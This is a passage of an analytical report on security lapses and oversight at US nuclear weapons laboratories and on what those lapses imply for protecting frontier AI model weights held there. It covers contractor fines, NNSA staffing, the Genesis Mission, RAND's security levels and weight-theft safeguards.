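People often quote this without the first two words. In ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 24*, Mies called "failed experiment" a "mischaracterization" when applied to the agency as a whole. He said the panel meant that the way officials carried out the 1999 law never achieved what Congress intended. Augustine and Mies also made clear in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* that the viability of the nuclear deterrent was not in question.

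Their final report, which the National Academies quoted, described the governance of the weapons complex as "inefficient and ineffective". It covered management in general, so it offers little evidence on whether secrets were safer than in 1999. A National Academies panel began tracking the agency's reforms in 2016, and GAO later examined another set, the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative.

The reviewers broadly agree that the NNSA did not become the separate, clearly accountable agency Congress had wanted. It is much harder to establish whether the NNSA reduced the number of lapses, because incident counts are unreliable. The later cases at Los Alamos and Sandia are evidence against the reform, but they don't show what would have happened without it.

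### New contractors at Los Alamos

Richardson called the University of California's security performance "unacceptable" in June 2000, according to Arms Control Today, and the department considered giving responsibility for security to someone else. The university kept the Los Alamos contract for six more years.

In 2006 a consortium, Los Alamos National Security, took over from the university. Police found the classified files in the mobile home that October, and GAO later described the case as the latest in almost a decade of high-profile incidents. Managers under both contractors shared the blame. The loss of the item that Los Alamos had recorded as shipped to Nevada in 2007 was harder to blame on the university. But the laboratory greatly reduced its stock of removable media during these years, continuing work begun under the university.

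A second consortium, Triad National Security, replaced the first in November 2018. The department's October 2024 letter about phones and coffee makers, issued while Triad ran the lab, carried no fine. That may be a sign of progress, but lapses under earlier contractors took years to come to light. There is too little public evidence to judge whether the 2018 change improved security.

A new contractor can also change only part of a laboratory, because it brings new senior managers but keeps most of the staff, buildings and computers. The University of California has belonged to both consortia. Still, the possibility of losing the contract may have more effect on a company than replacing the company has on a laboratory.

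### How the department fines a contractor

The 1999 panel cited a complaint that the government had no adequate way to punish or reward contractors for day-to-day security, short of ending the contract. The department can now fine them under section 234B of the Atomic Energy Act. The procedure is in a federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. Part 824, and the Department of Energy explains how it uses the regulation in a policy statement. A case normally goes through these steps:

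1. Enforcement staff investigate a possible violation. They can close the case once the contractor has corrected the problem, with or without a warning letter.
2. If they think a violation occurred and may deserve a fine, they usually hold a conference with the contractor. The public normally can't attend.
3. The director of enforcement issues a preliminary notice of violation with a proposed fine.
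4. The contractor replies. It can admit the violation and pay, admit it but ask for a smaller fine, or deny it.
5. The director drops the case or issues a final notice, with or without a fine.
6. A contractor that still objects can go before an administrative law judge or a federal court.

When a case involves an NNSA contractor, the director consults the NNSA administrator before deciding to issue only a letter. The agency therefore has a say in the decision, even though its own field office may have missed the problem.

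The starting amount depends on the severity level. The dollar figures below use the 2014 maximum, calculated from that year's Nevada case. Four Level II violations in that case carried a possible total penalty of $220,000.

| Severity level | What it covers | Share of the maximum | Amount in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Actual harm to national security, or a high potential for it | 100% | $110,000 |
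| II | Significant carelessness that could lead to harm | 50% | $55,000 |
| III | Less serious, but more than a minor concern | 10% | $11,000 |

The maximum rises with inflation. The $196,350 fine proposed in October 2026 over the Santa Barbara case would fit a maximum of about $187,000 and a 50 percent discount, but this is only an inference from the total.

Officials can raise or lower the starting amount of a penalty based on how long the violation lasted, whether the contractor had a warning and whether anyone acted deliberately. A senior manager's involvement can make a case more serious, but a manager's ignorance of the violation doesn't lower the penalty. A shortage of money doesn't excuse a violation, though a contractor can ask for an exemption from a rule it can't afford to follow.

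The discounts are mainly meant to get contractors to find, report and fix their own problems early. In the 2015 Los Alamos case, the starting fine for two Level I violations and one Level II violation was $275,000. The department proposed 10 percent less, and the final fine was 30 percent less.

The maximum fine applies to each violation on each day. At the 2014 rate, a contractor that knew about a Level I violation and hid it for 100 days could in theory have owed $11 million. Fines that large could be a serious threat, but those in the published cases have been much smaller.

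### Whether the fines deter anyone

A contractor earns a yearly fee for running a laboratory, and the government can withhold part of it for poor performance. After the 2004 Los Alamos shutdown, the NNSA withheld $5.8 million of the University of California's possible fee, almost twice the record $3 million fine it proposed in 2007.

The fines in the later cases mostly ran from about $100,000 to just under $600,000. GAO reported in September 2026 that the NNSA spends over $20 billion a year on nine of the contracts, an average of more than $2.2 billion each. If a contractor earned a hypothetical 1 percent fee on an average contract, or about $22 million a year, the Santa Barbara fine would equal a little over three days of that fee.

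A company probably wouldn't change how it runs a laboratory to avoid losing three days' fee. The delay weakens the threat further, since the manager responsible may have left by the time a notice arrives. Sandia's contractors were fined in 2015, reached a settlement in 2021 and received another notice in 2022, which also suggests that the penalties don't deter lapses.

Small penalties also weaken the discounts, because a company that wouldn't be more careful to avoid a $200,000 penalty probably wouldn't be more honest to save $100,000.

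The claim that the fines themselves are a strong deterrent has little support, although nobody can count the lapses that a fear of fines prevented. A large cut in the contractor's fee, or the loss of the contract, is a more credible deterrent. The fines still have some value, because a published notice puts the department's findings on record and embarrasses a company that may soon be bidding for another contract. The department also doesn't intend fines to put a contractor out of business, and would end the contract if it wanted the company gone.

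### Fewer federal overseers

By the second quarter of fiscal 2026, the NNSA was down to 1,755 federal employees. GAO attributed the fall to very limited hiring and to employees choosing to retire or resign.

Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), citing the full GAO report, reports that the agency hired only 35 people over four quarters while 256 left, even though the government's hiring freeze exempted national security positions. It also reports that staff in mission-critical occupations fell by 13.6 percent, from 983 to 849.

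Officials blamed staff losses for the reduced oversight of nuclear materials. One field office, which GAO did not name, lost about 40 percent of the staff who provide this oversight. The Los Alamos field office lost about 18 percent of its overall staff. The Nevada and Y-12 offices, which do not oversee national laboratories, lost about 21 and 15 percent, respectively.

Information security is a separate task, but an office that lost two-fifths of its security staff probably could not maintain all its other checks.

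The 1999 panel had complained that too many federal employees were supervising the laboratories, so a smaller staff is not necessarily worse. Removing a redundant layer of approvals might have given the laboratories clearer instructions. But the NNSA lost whoever decided to leave, and GAO found that it had halted its workforce planning. An earlier study for the agency had put the best staffing level at 2,369 full-time positions by fiscal 2026. Full-time positions are not quite the same measure as a count of employees, but the gap between that figure and the agency's headcount is large.

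An NNSA spokesperson described the early reductions as "manageable" in USA Today's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*. Officials later told GAO that they hoped to make up for lost staff with technology, including AI, but acknowledged that a lack of expertise and restrictions on using AI in classified settings limited what it could do. The agency has asked for $577.1 million for federal salaries and expenses in fiscal 2027, up from $525 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

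The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments has continued enforcement despite its own reduced staff. It completed 18 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, including four preliminary notices and ten letters, and reported that the number was still rising. These actions covered safety as well as security. The office judged that sites were generally protecting nuclear material and other assets properly, but were not consistently fixing security weaknesses in ways that kept them from recurring.

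### Fewer rules from headquarters

On 13 August 2026 the department announced its revised directives for the laboratories, plants and other sites. It argued that outdated and duplicate requirements take scientists away from their work, according to *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026). The department presented the changes as the result of more than 30 years of recommendations from GAO, Congress, the National Academies and others, and said they would let sites work faster without compromising safety or security.

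The 1999 panel's findings give this argument some support. A laboratory that receives contradictory instructions from several offices may follow none of them well, and removing duplication could clarify who is responsible.

The main objection is that fewer detailed rules leave more to the judgement of contractors and the federal staff who check them. Two weeks after the announcement, GAO's *DOE Contracting* examined how contractors at nuclear cleanup sites oversee their own performance. Camden's *GAO Urges DOE to Set Clearer Standards for Cleanup Oversight* (2026) reports that the department had no clear criteria for evaluating this self-oversight at Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos. The review covered cleanup work, not the protection of weapon secrets, but the department depends on contractors' self-assessments in both.

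The dispute is therefore about whether the field offices can make the extra judgments. A capable office could use the new freedom to concentrate on the most important secrets, but one that has just lost many of its security specialists may have to accept the contractor's plan largely as written. The department made the two changes separately, but their effects will be hard to distinguish.

### Secure rooms at headquarters

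The department has also had trouble following security rules at its own headquarters. *Allegations of Management Concerns at the Department of Energy's Office of Intelligence*, a report from the department's Office of Inspector General dated 30 December 2024, followed an anonymous complaint about rooms for highly classified intelligence in the Forrestal Building in Washington. The office that used the rooms also runs counterintelligence for the whole department.

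About 43 percent of the rooms were operating on temporary approvals that had expired, some in March 2020. The same share had not received the required technical security reviews. About 57 percent had gone several years without the annual self-assessments. All these percentages are close to multiples of one-seventh, so there may have been as few as seven rooms. The inspectors did not report that anyone had overheard or taken anything.

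The lack of follow-up is more worrying than the percentages. The Office of Enterprise Assessments found problems with the rooms in 2008, and in 2013 it found that the intelligence office had made no formal plan to correct them. It found missing self-assessments again in 2018. In February 2024 officials told the inspectors that there had never been a corrective action plan for any of these reviews. They blamed a staff shortage, since only a few people were responsible for more than 90 such rooms across the department.

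The office began to catch up in 2023, though it updated most of the self-assessments only after the inspection had started. It accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations and promised to complete the work by the end of 2025.

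## AI models and computing placed at the laboratories

The department brought commercial AI models into the laboratories while its federal staff was shrinking. In August 2025 Los Alamos announced that it was running an OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer. That November President Trump ordered the department to link the laboratories' computers, data and AI tools in a single national platform, under the Genesis Mission programme. In June 2026 the NNSA opened a classified cloud with Amazon. The department has also looked for sites on its land for AI data centres. Only some of these arrangements require a laboratory to protect model weights.

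### Two ways to use a company's model

A laboratory can use a commercial model over a network. A scientist types a question, and the company's servers run the model and return the answer. The weights stay with the company, so the laboratory has no copy to lose, but it has to trust the company with whatever the scientist typed.

The company can also install the model on the laboratory's own computer. This suits secret work because questions and answers stay on site, but the laboratory also holds a copy of the model's weights, which someone has to protect.

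Hundreds of scientists can query an installed model even if only a few administrators can open the files containing its weights. In that case, the security of the weights depends on who those administrators are, whether the system records copying, and whether the files are encrypted.

Using a commercial AI model for classified work does not make its weights a government secret. A drive from a classified computer generally has to be protected as classified until someone reviews its contents, but the same weights may also be on the company's ordinary servers.

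### OpenAI's model on Venado

In January 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an agreement to put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes a plan to deploy o1 or another model from the same series with Microsoft. These "reasoning" models work through a problem in steps before they answer. Los Alamos said the plan was to install the models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network.

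By 28 August 2025 both had happened. Venado was running o3, a later model in the series, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The machine has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips and ranked 19th among the world's fastest supercomputers. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories share it for work such as studying how plutonium ages and checking safeguards against biological threats. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said this was the first time OpenAI's reasoning models had done national security work on a government computer like this one.

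Running a model requires loading its weights, so a copy of o3 must have been on Venado. This is a clear case of a frontier company's weights being held on a laboratory machine and used for classified work. The August announcement doesn't specify who manages the files, whether they are encrypted, or whether OpenAI or Microsoft would share the blame for a theft.

A thief would gain much less from the copy of o3 now than in 2025, when o3 was among the most capable models in the world. Newer models have long since overtaken it, and a newer model in its place would be a more attractive target.

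Los Alamos had experience with OpenAI's models before it installed one. OpenAI says their joint work began in July 2024, when they started exploring how to use AI safely in biology. That October, the laboratory published a report on o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

### Other companies and other laboratories

Los Alamos said that by the time of the Venado announcement, laboratories across the national system regularly used OpenAI models in hundreds of scientific and national security applications. That figure doesn't separate models installed at the laboratories from models used over a network, or classified work from open research. The statement is good evidence that the laboratories rely on OpenAI's models, but not that each laboratory has a copy of the weights.

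Anthropic and Google, two other developers of frontier models, are among 11 companies that have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's industry consortium. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the largest pledges were $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Credits normally pay for time on a company's own servers, so the pledges suggest that scientists will use these companies' models, but don't show that Anthropic or Google has given a laboratory any model weights.

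The department's descriptions of the Genesis platform also leave unclear whether model weights are stored at the laboratories. Research teams get advanced models "made available through industry partners", according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The partners could provide these models while keeping the weights in their own data centres.

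### The Genesis Mission order

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order Trump signed on 24 November, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and sets up the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is meant to combine the laboratories' supercomputers with secure commercial clouds, scientific datasets, AI models, automated laboratory equipment and AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision.

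Energy Secretary Chris Wright builds and operates the platform, and he put Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, in charge within the department. The president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies; Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) identifies him as Michael Kratsios. The laboratories' operating contractors run most of the machines the platform depends on, but the order gives them no separate duties, so the Secretary has to bind them through their contracts.

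| Deadline | Date | What the Secretary had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data securely |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for experiments directed by AI |
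| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |

The order requires the platform to meet the rules on classification and cybersecurity and to guard against compromised suppliers. Outside collaborators must follow "uniform and stringent" rules on access to data, models and computers, and the Secretary must set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users. The order doesn't define those standards, specify a clearance level or exclude any nationality, and it doesn't mention model weights. Other federal agencies that contribute data are only "encouraged" to take suitable security measures.

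Apart from the 120-day plan for adding data, none of the security duties has a deadline. The Secretary must report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users, research results and partnerships, but the required topics don't include security incidents.

Some of this vagueness is normal, because executive orders usually leave details to the agencies. Existing law also still applies, including the ban on most citizens of four countries at the weapons laboratories. But the quality of the vetting depends on rules that the department writes for itself.

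### The first year

The department showed the platform in public on 22 July 2026, a month before the last deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the demonstration had been delayed several times. *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Platform Demo at Technology Summit* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that it was a recorded video. A video can show what the designers intend but is weak evidence that the platform works for hundreds of research teams at once.

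On the same day, the department chose 278 projects whose teams would get access. National laboratories led 87 of them and universities led 168, and the participants included 157 companies. By the mission's first anniversary, the total had risen to 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's fact sheet *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The department had also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online at Oak Ridge. The fact sheet calls such machines and tools "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general, not just for AI smarter than people.

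NNSA (2026) also reported an early result in weapons work, announcing in June that it had used AI and 3D printing to develop an experimental flight test vehicle, Aires Tide, faster and more cheaply than usual.

Access is likely to widen, as the Department of Energy plans to open parts of the platform to qualified researchers and companies. About 20 federal agencies now take part in the mission, and in June 2026 the department agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Most of the people involved will probably never handle model weights, but every new institution adds accounts that someone has to vet and eventually close.

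The Genesis Mission has been held back by a lack of funding and of data ready for AI. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Gil as saying that the mission was "limited by funding". Both houses of Congress rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work, but as of late November Congress had not passed a budget for the year. Gil also said that preparing the government's old datasets for AI would still take a huge effort.

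### A classified cloud with Amazon

On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it and Amazon Web Services had set up a cloud for Secret Restricted Data. A cloud lets many sites share computers and storage instead of each running its own. This cloud was the first to receive what the agency calls "enterprise authorization" for such data, presumably an approval covering the whole weapons complex.

The cloud connects the weapons laboratories with plants and other sites that are not national laboratories. Designers and manufacturers can use the same tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis. The cloud will also run the NNSA's first Genesis Mission projects.

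Anyone who can read these files needs a Q clearance, and the same should apply to any Amazon employee whose job gives them access to the contents.

The agency's announcement doesn't name any AI model in the cloud or give the computers' location. If the NNSA runs a commercial model there, its weights will be somewhere other than an ordinary company server or a laboratory's own machine. Responsibility for them would depend on how the NNSA, Amazon and the model's developer divided the work. For example, Amazon might control the buildings and hardware while the NNSA decided who could log in.

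A shared cloud has security advantages because one skilled team can update every machine and staff have less reason to carry files between sites on removable media. But it also puts more information behind the same controls, so a mistake in those controls could expose more than a mistake at one laboratory would.

### Data centres on department land

The department has explored putting AI data centres on its land, close to its supercomputers. It identified 16 possible sites in 2025, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). The department's land includes weapons plants and cleanup sites, so some of the 16 may not be at national laboratories.

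A laboratory would not gain control of a company's model weights just because the company's data centre was on federal land. Under an ordinary site lease, the company rents the land, builds the data centre and installs its own servers. Its employees run the machines and control the passwords and encryption keys. The neighbouring laboratory might share a road and a power line with the data centre but have no access to its computers.

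The department's security orders would bind a tenant only if the lease included them. Its fines for security violations cover classified information, so they would not normally apply to the theft of commercial AI model weights.

A lease could still give the department a larger role by requiring federal guards, background checks or regular inspections, or by reserving some of the computing for government work. If the laboratory's staff then ran government models in part of the building, they would have custody of those models' weights, whoever owned the land. Customers would therefore learn little about who could copy a model from a company's claim that its data centre was on a guarded nuclear site.

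### Models the government might build

Under the Genesis order, the department is already expected to train its own "scientific foundation models". These are large models, trained on data from a field such as chemistry or materials science, that researchers can adapt to particular problems. Their weights could be valuable, but the models are narrower than the general-purpose ones that OpenAI and its rivals sell.

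In August 2026 the department asked researchers and companies for advice on a further plan to build open-weight models under the Genesis Mission (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a laboratory would need to keep them secret only until release, if at all. It would still have to make sure that nobody had tampered with them and that the training data contained nothing secret.

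If a model trained on weapon designs could reproduce them, its weights would presumably be Restricted Data too, and the laboratory would have to guard them like a weapons code. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) promises AI systems to help keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable, but doesn't specify whether the department will train them on classified data.

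A national project could go much further by building a general-purpose frontier model at a laboratory or moving companies' most advanced model weights there. The laboratories are attractive hosts because they have supercomputers, classified networks and thousands of employees with clearances, although their security record may count against them. The order's comparison with the Manhattan Project encourages the idea, and its platform is supposed to support large-scale training.

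But the order doesn't direct the laboratories to do either. It provides for "model-sharing agreements" with outside partners, which could cover anything from a login to a full copy of the weights. Axios reported that Gil wants Congress to write the Genesis Mission into law. The order doesn't settle who is responsible for weights at a laboratory, but a law could.

### Who governs AI in the department

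In its report of 17 December 2025, the inspector general's office named AI and cybersecurity among the department's main management challenges. On AI, it said the department "should establish a comprehensive governance framework". MeriTalk, a trade publication, put the AI point a little more strongly, reporting that the department "lacks an enterprise-wide framework" to govern both AI and cybersecurity. The department already had an AI strategy, and officials said they were writing a compliance plan that would cover security and risk.

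The finding on cybersecurity was firmer. The department had no central organization to oversee risks across all its sites or to collect and compare information about attacks as they happened. Some contractors were still working to outdated requirements, and officials often said nobody had paid for the new ones. Some sites took instructions from their local federal office but not from the department's chief information officer. Staff at some sites resisted that officer's requests, calling them "unfunded mandates".

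Local control has advantages because a particle physics laboratory and a weapons laboratory face different threats. It is harder to justify when a platform connects them. If weak security at one laboratory lets an intruder steal a researcher's login, the intruder may be able to reach models or data at another, and staff who see only their own network may not recognize the attack.

The department had started building a central view of its cybersecurity, with new dashboards due in October 2025. But it had lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees that year, and the inspector general listed a shortage of cybersecurity staff among the problems.

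The inspector general's report is a short survey of known problems, based partly on earlier audits. The inspector general did not test any AI system for it, and released it before the platform's demonstration and the opening of the classified cloud. The report is therefore evidence that the department was poorly organized to supervise these projects, but not that either project is insecure.

A later audit by the accounting firm KPMG found that some of the problems had persisted. KPMG examined how the department governs cybersecurity and information technology and made 11 recommendations in eight areas, according to Executive Gov. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in June that the department still needed to comply better with federal requirements and properly assess its staffing needs. Managers accepted the recommendations.

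## How the recorded failures would apply to frontier model weights

Most of the recorded lapses involved weapon data, which carries different risks from model weights. A frontier model's weights are far larger than the files Wen Ho Lee copied, fewer people need to open them, and a thief needs less expertise to use them. Taking printed pages home would therefore be less serious, but an open port on a classified computer would be at least as dangerous.

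### Weapon files and weights compared

Lee copied about 806 megabytes. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, roughly 1,240 times as much. One trillion parameters is a realistic assumption, since *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) already put the largest models in the terabyte range.

Before Lee made his tapes, only two secure computer systems in the world held the complete weapon design portfolio, according to Reno and Freeh. Weapon designers had to open those files to do their jobs, but thousands of people can use a model without opening its files. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that about 15,000 laboratory scientists would get access to OpenAI's models, and they need only the models' answers. But every machine that runs a model has to load its weights, so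 a popular model's weights are on many machines, and a thief could steal them from any one.

Weapon files are only part of what a thief would need. When Stephen Younger warned about Lee's files, he assumed a skilled user, who would also need nuclear material and factories. Intelligence officials told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that the codes were of little use without test data, which they said Lee had not taken. They were probably wrong about what he took, since Reno and Freeh listed test data among the files, but their point about the codes is still valid.

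Weights are much closer to a finished product. RAND named only two other things a thief would need: computing power to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights. It estimated the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief could also use the model without the company's filters and monitoring.

An owner can change a stolen password but cannot undo the theft of a design or model, because the copy keeps working. RAND cites leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, though it treats only one as a clear case. Both companies had given copies to outside users, as a company also does when it installs a model at a laboratory.

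Weights lose their value faster than weapon designs, though. Details of a 1980s warhead are still secret, while newer models overtook the o3 model at Los Alamos within months. Delaying a thief by a year is therefore worth more for weights.

People can also carry weapon secrets in their heads, as Peter Lee and Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni did, but nobody can memorize a terabyte of model weights. People can remember methods for building a model, however, and a later RAND report on these "algorithmic insights" found them far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people. A laboratory that only ran a company's model might never learn them, but one that trained a frontier model would have to protect them too.

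Weapon data and model weights may not remain distinct. An NNSA official told Sandia Lab News (2025) that the agency would need a lasting ability to train AI models on its classified data. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has proposed using its weapons test data to build "frontier-class AI models". A thief who copied such a model might get both a capable general assistant and some weapon secrets.

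### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

The tapes Lee used held 115 megabytes each, according to Daté. In 1994 the size of a modern model would have protected it from a thief with a tape drive, but the table shows that size no longer offers that protection. The last two rows use illustrative speeds.

| Way out | Lee's 806 megabytes | A one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Tapes like Lee's | About 7, if full | About 8,700 |
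| Network at 100 megabits per second | About 1 minute | About 22 hours |
| Portable drive at 1 gigabyte per second | About 1 second | About 17 minutes |
| Network capped at 0.1 megabits per second | About 18 hours | About 2.5 years |

A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. A guard searching people at the door is looking for the same small object whether it holds a weapons code or a frontier model, so the model's larger file size doesn't make the search easier.

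Limits on outgoing traffic protect large files much better than small ones. Under the cap in the last row, sending out Lee's files would take less than a day, but sending out a large model would take years. The cap would still allow about 12,500 characters of text a second, enough for five answers of 2,500 characters each. That is 432,000 answers a day, or about 29 for each of 15,000 scientists sharing one machine.

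In practice, people would want most of those answers during working hours, and AI agents that write code or run long tasks produce far more text. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would work very well at little cost, while others thought they would fail and also get in the way of legitimate work.

A cap on outgoing data belongs at the boundary of the machines that hold the weights, which normally send out only answers. Laboratories send large scientific datasets over their open networks, so an extra terabyte might not stand out there. A thief who got inside the boundary could also shrink the file before copying it out. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would halve the copying time, usually with a small loss of quality.

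No cap can prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers, because it takes much less data than copying the weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) mentions OpenAI's suggestion that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's o1 model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

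| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, no personal devices nearby |
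| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND meant the levels as a guide, not a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the top ones. A few thought the SL3 measures were enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the report's lead author, Nevo, later proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

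In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for that level, with 2028 or 2029 as the target. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. In their design, the weights stay in an "enclave" that runs only tested and signed software. Nobody may be alone in the surrounding secure area, wireless devices are banned, and hardware caps outgoing traffic.

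No public assessment seems to have rated a national laboratory on RAND's SL scale. The laboratories' isolated classified networks would meet one SL5 requirement, but RAND also says SL5 protection should match the rules for Top Secret intelligence in special compartments. Lee's files were only Secret, and the NNSA's new Amazon cloud is for Secret data.

Some of the department's unclassified systems would struggle to meet even SL1, which requires the kind of software updates and access logs that inspectors found missing. Nobody should keep frontier weights on those systems, and not all of them were at laboratories. But a laboratory could have excellent physical security and poor software security, and RAND warned that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another.

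### Which failures would expose weights

Moving weights to an open network, as Lee moved weapon codes in 1993, would expose them to anyone who broke in. This is a realistic danger, since Chinese hackers entered the networks of three laboratories in 2024. Two of the controls that failed in Lee's case depended on people. Lee judged the classification of his own files, and nobody followed up the alerts. A hardware cap around the weights would work even if a user lied and nobody read the alerts. Thiergart and colleagues would also require two people to authorize critical operations on the weights. That rule would have forced Lee to recruit or deceive a colleague, which he might have managed, since he got one to teach him how to make tapes.

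A lost drive would expose model weights only if whoever found it could read it. Encryption mostly prevents that, as long as the key is stored separately. Encrypting drives would be a large improvement over how the drives that went missing in 2000 seem to have been protected, since the director of Los Alamos knew of no password on them.

Old disks removed from servers need the same care. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends storing retired hardware securely, tracking each transfer, and destroying it. Los Alamos has a poor history with this control, since its investigators repeatedly concluded that someone had probably destroyed a missing item without recording it.

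The strictest security plans could bring removable media back. The draft standard bars direct network links between enclaves, so large transfers would require encrypted disks. This could affect the weapons laboratories, which have been training one model across their three sites, according to Sandia Lab News. In this "federated" training, each site normally keeps its own data and sends the others changes to the weights. If those changes exceeded the cap, the laboratories would again have to move and count disks, though losing an encrypted one would be much less serious.

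Staff taking files is the failure most likely to expose weights. In 2006, a contract employee at Los Alamos used an open port and a memory stick to take classified files home. Today, someone who could open the weight files could take a terabyte in much the same way.

The old methods of printing and photographing would be useless for stealing weights, however. The government equated Lee's 806 megabytes to more than 400,000 printed pages, so a terabyte would fill about 500 million pages. A forbidden phone could still record a password or a conversation about how a model works, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a computer.

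The main safeguard against insiders is to let almost nobody read the weight files. Users would get answers through software with no copying function, technicians would disable unused ports, and a few administrators would work in pairs. The US National Security Agency introduced a similar two-person rule for sensitive tasks after Edward Snowden's leaks, according to AI Frontiers. Some of RAND's experts insisted that access must be cut to the low tens of people, while others called this unnecessary or impractical. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company would not require direct access to the full weights.

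The laboratories' problem with unapproved systems would take a different form with weights. A terabyte of weights is too large to email by mistake. An engineer is more likely to put a spare copy on a less secure machine for testing or backup. RAND lists such copies among the ways thieves reach weights, because a thief who takes a copy doesn't have to get past the stronger security around the original.

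Laboratories could store the weights centrally and monitor every copy. They could also use "confidential computing", which keeps weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip, so a stray copy would be unreadable elsewhere. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this as a next step. The technology was not ready for everyday use in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026, including commercial designs that don't try to withstand a physical attack on the chip.

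Late reporting could waste the only chance to stop a theft of weights, though it would not expose them by itself. In 2000, staff had to report missing drives within eight hours. A report that fast could interrupt a 22-hour transfer after about a third of the file had been sent, and an incomplete set of weights would probably be of little use. The laboratory's director did not hear about the missing drives for more than three weeks, long enough to send the whole model more than 20 times.

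If copying the weights to a portable drive takes 17 minutes, a person can't report it in time to stop it. The safeguard has to be automatic, such as a system that blocks the copy or cuts the connection. War on the Rocks (2025) criticized the government's approach to AI espionage for catching spies once they are inside rather than preventing the theft. The department's fines also come too late, since a penalty 31 months after a discovery can't recover a stolen model.

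### The case for laboratory custody

The laboratories already have several things that SL5 requires and a company would find hard to build: guarded sites, isolated networks and thousands of people with clearances. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but they aren't sure it is enough. Government contractors can also get encryption equipment certified to a higher standard than the draft's minimum.

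Laboratories can also call on the department's counterintelligence office, while an ordinary company may be unaware that American intelligence already knows about a job applicant.

Another argument is that a nuclear laboratory is a dangerous place to attack. According to CSIS, the United States could mistake a theft of commercial AI secrets there for spying on nuclear systems and respond more harshly. This might deter some governments, but it is an uncomfortable advantage to rely on because ordinary industrial espionage could turn into a nuclear crisis.

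The laboratories' lapses are also unusually visible because inspectors publish audits, the department publishes notices of violation, and Congress holds hearings. Outsiders can see that a problem has recurred and press for a repair, even when the government withholds the details. Published lapses are embarrassing, but a company can learn more from them than from assurances that everything is fine.

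### The case against it

The visible record of lapses is also the main argument against trusting the laboratories with weights. The lapses continued despite new contractors, a new agency and several sets of rules. Contractors often investigated them inadequately, and after a lapse involving weights they would have to establish quickly whether anyone had made a copy. Oversight is also limited, and the NNSA has been losing staff.

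A strict standard doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. The building rules in the draft SL5 standard come from the government's standard for secure intelligence rooms. The department let approvals expire for some of its own such rooms at headquarters, and an enclave would need the same routine upkeep for years.

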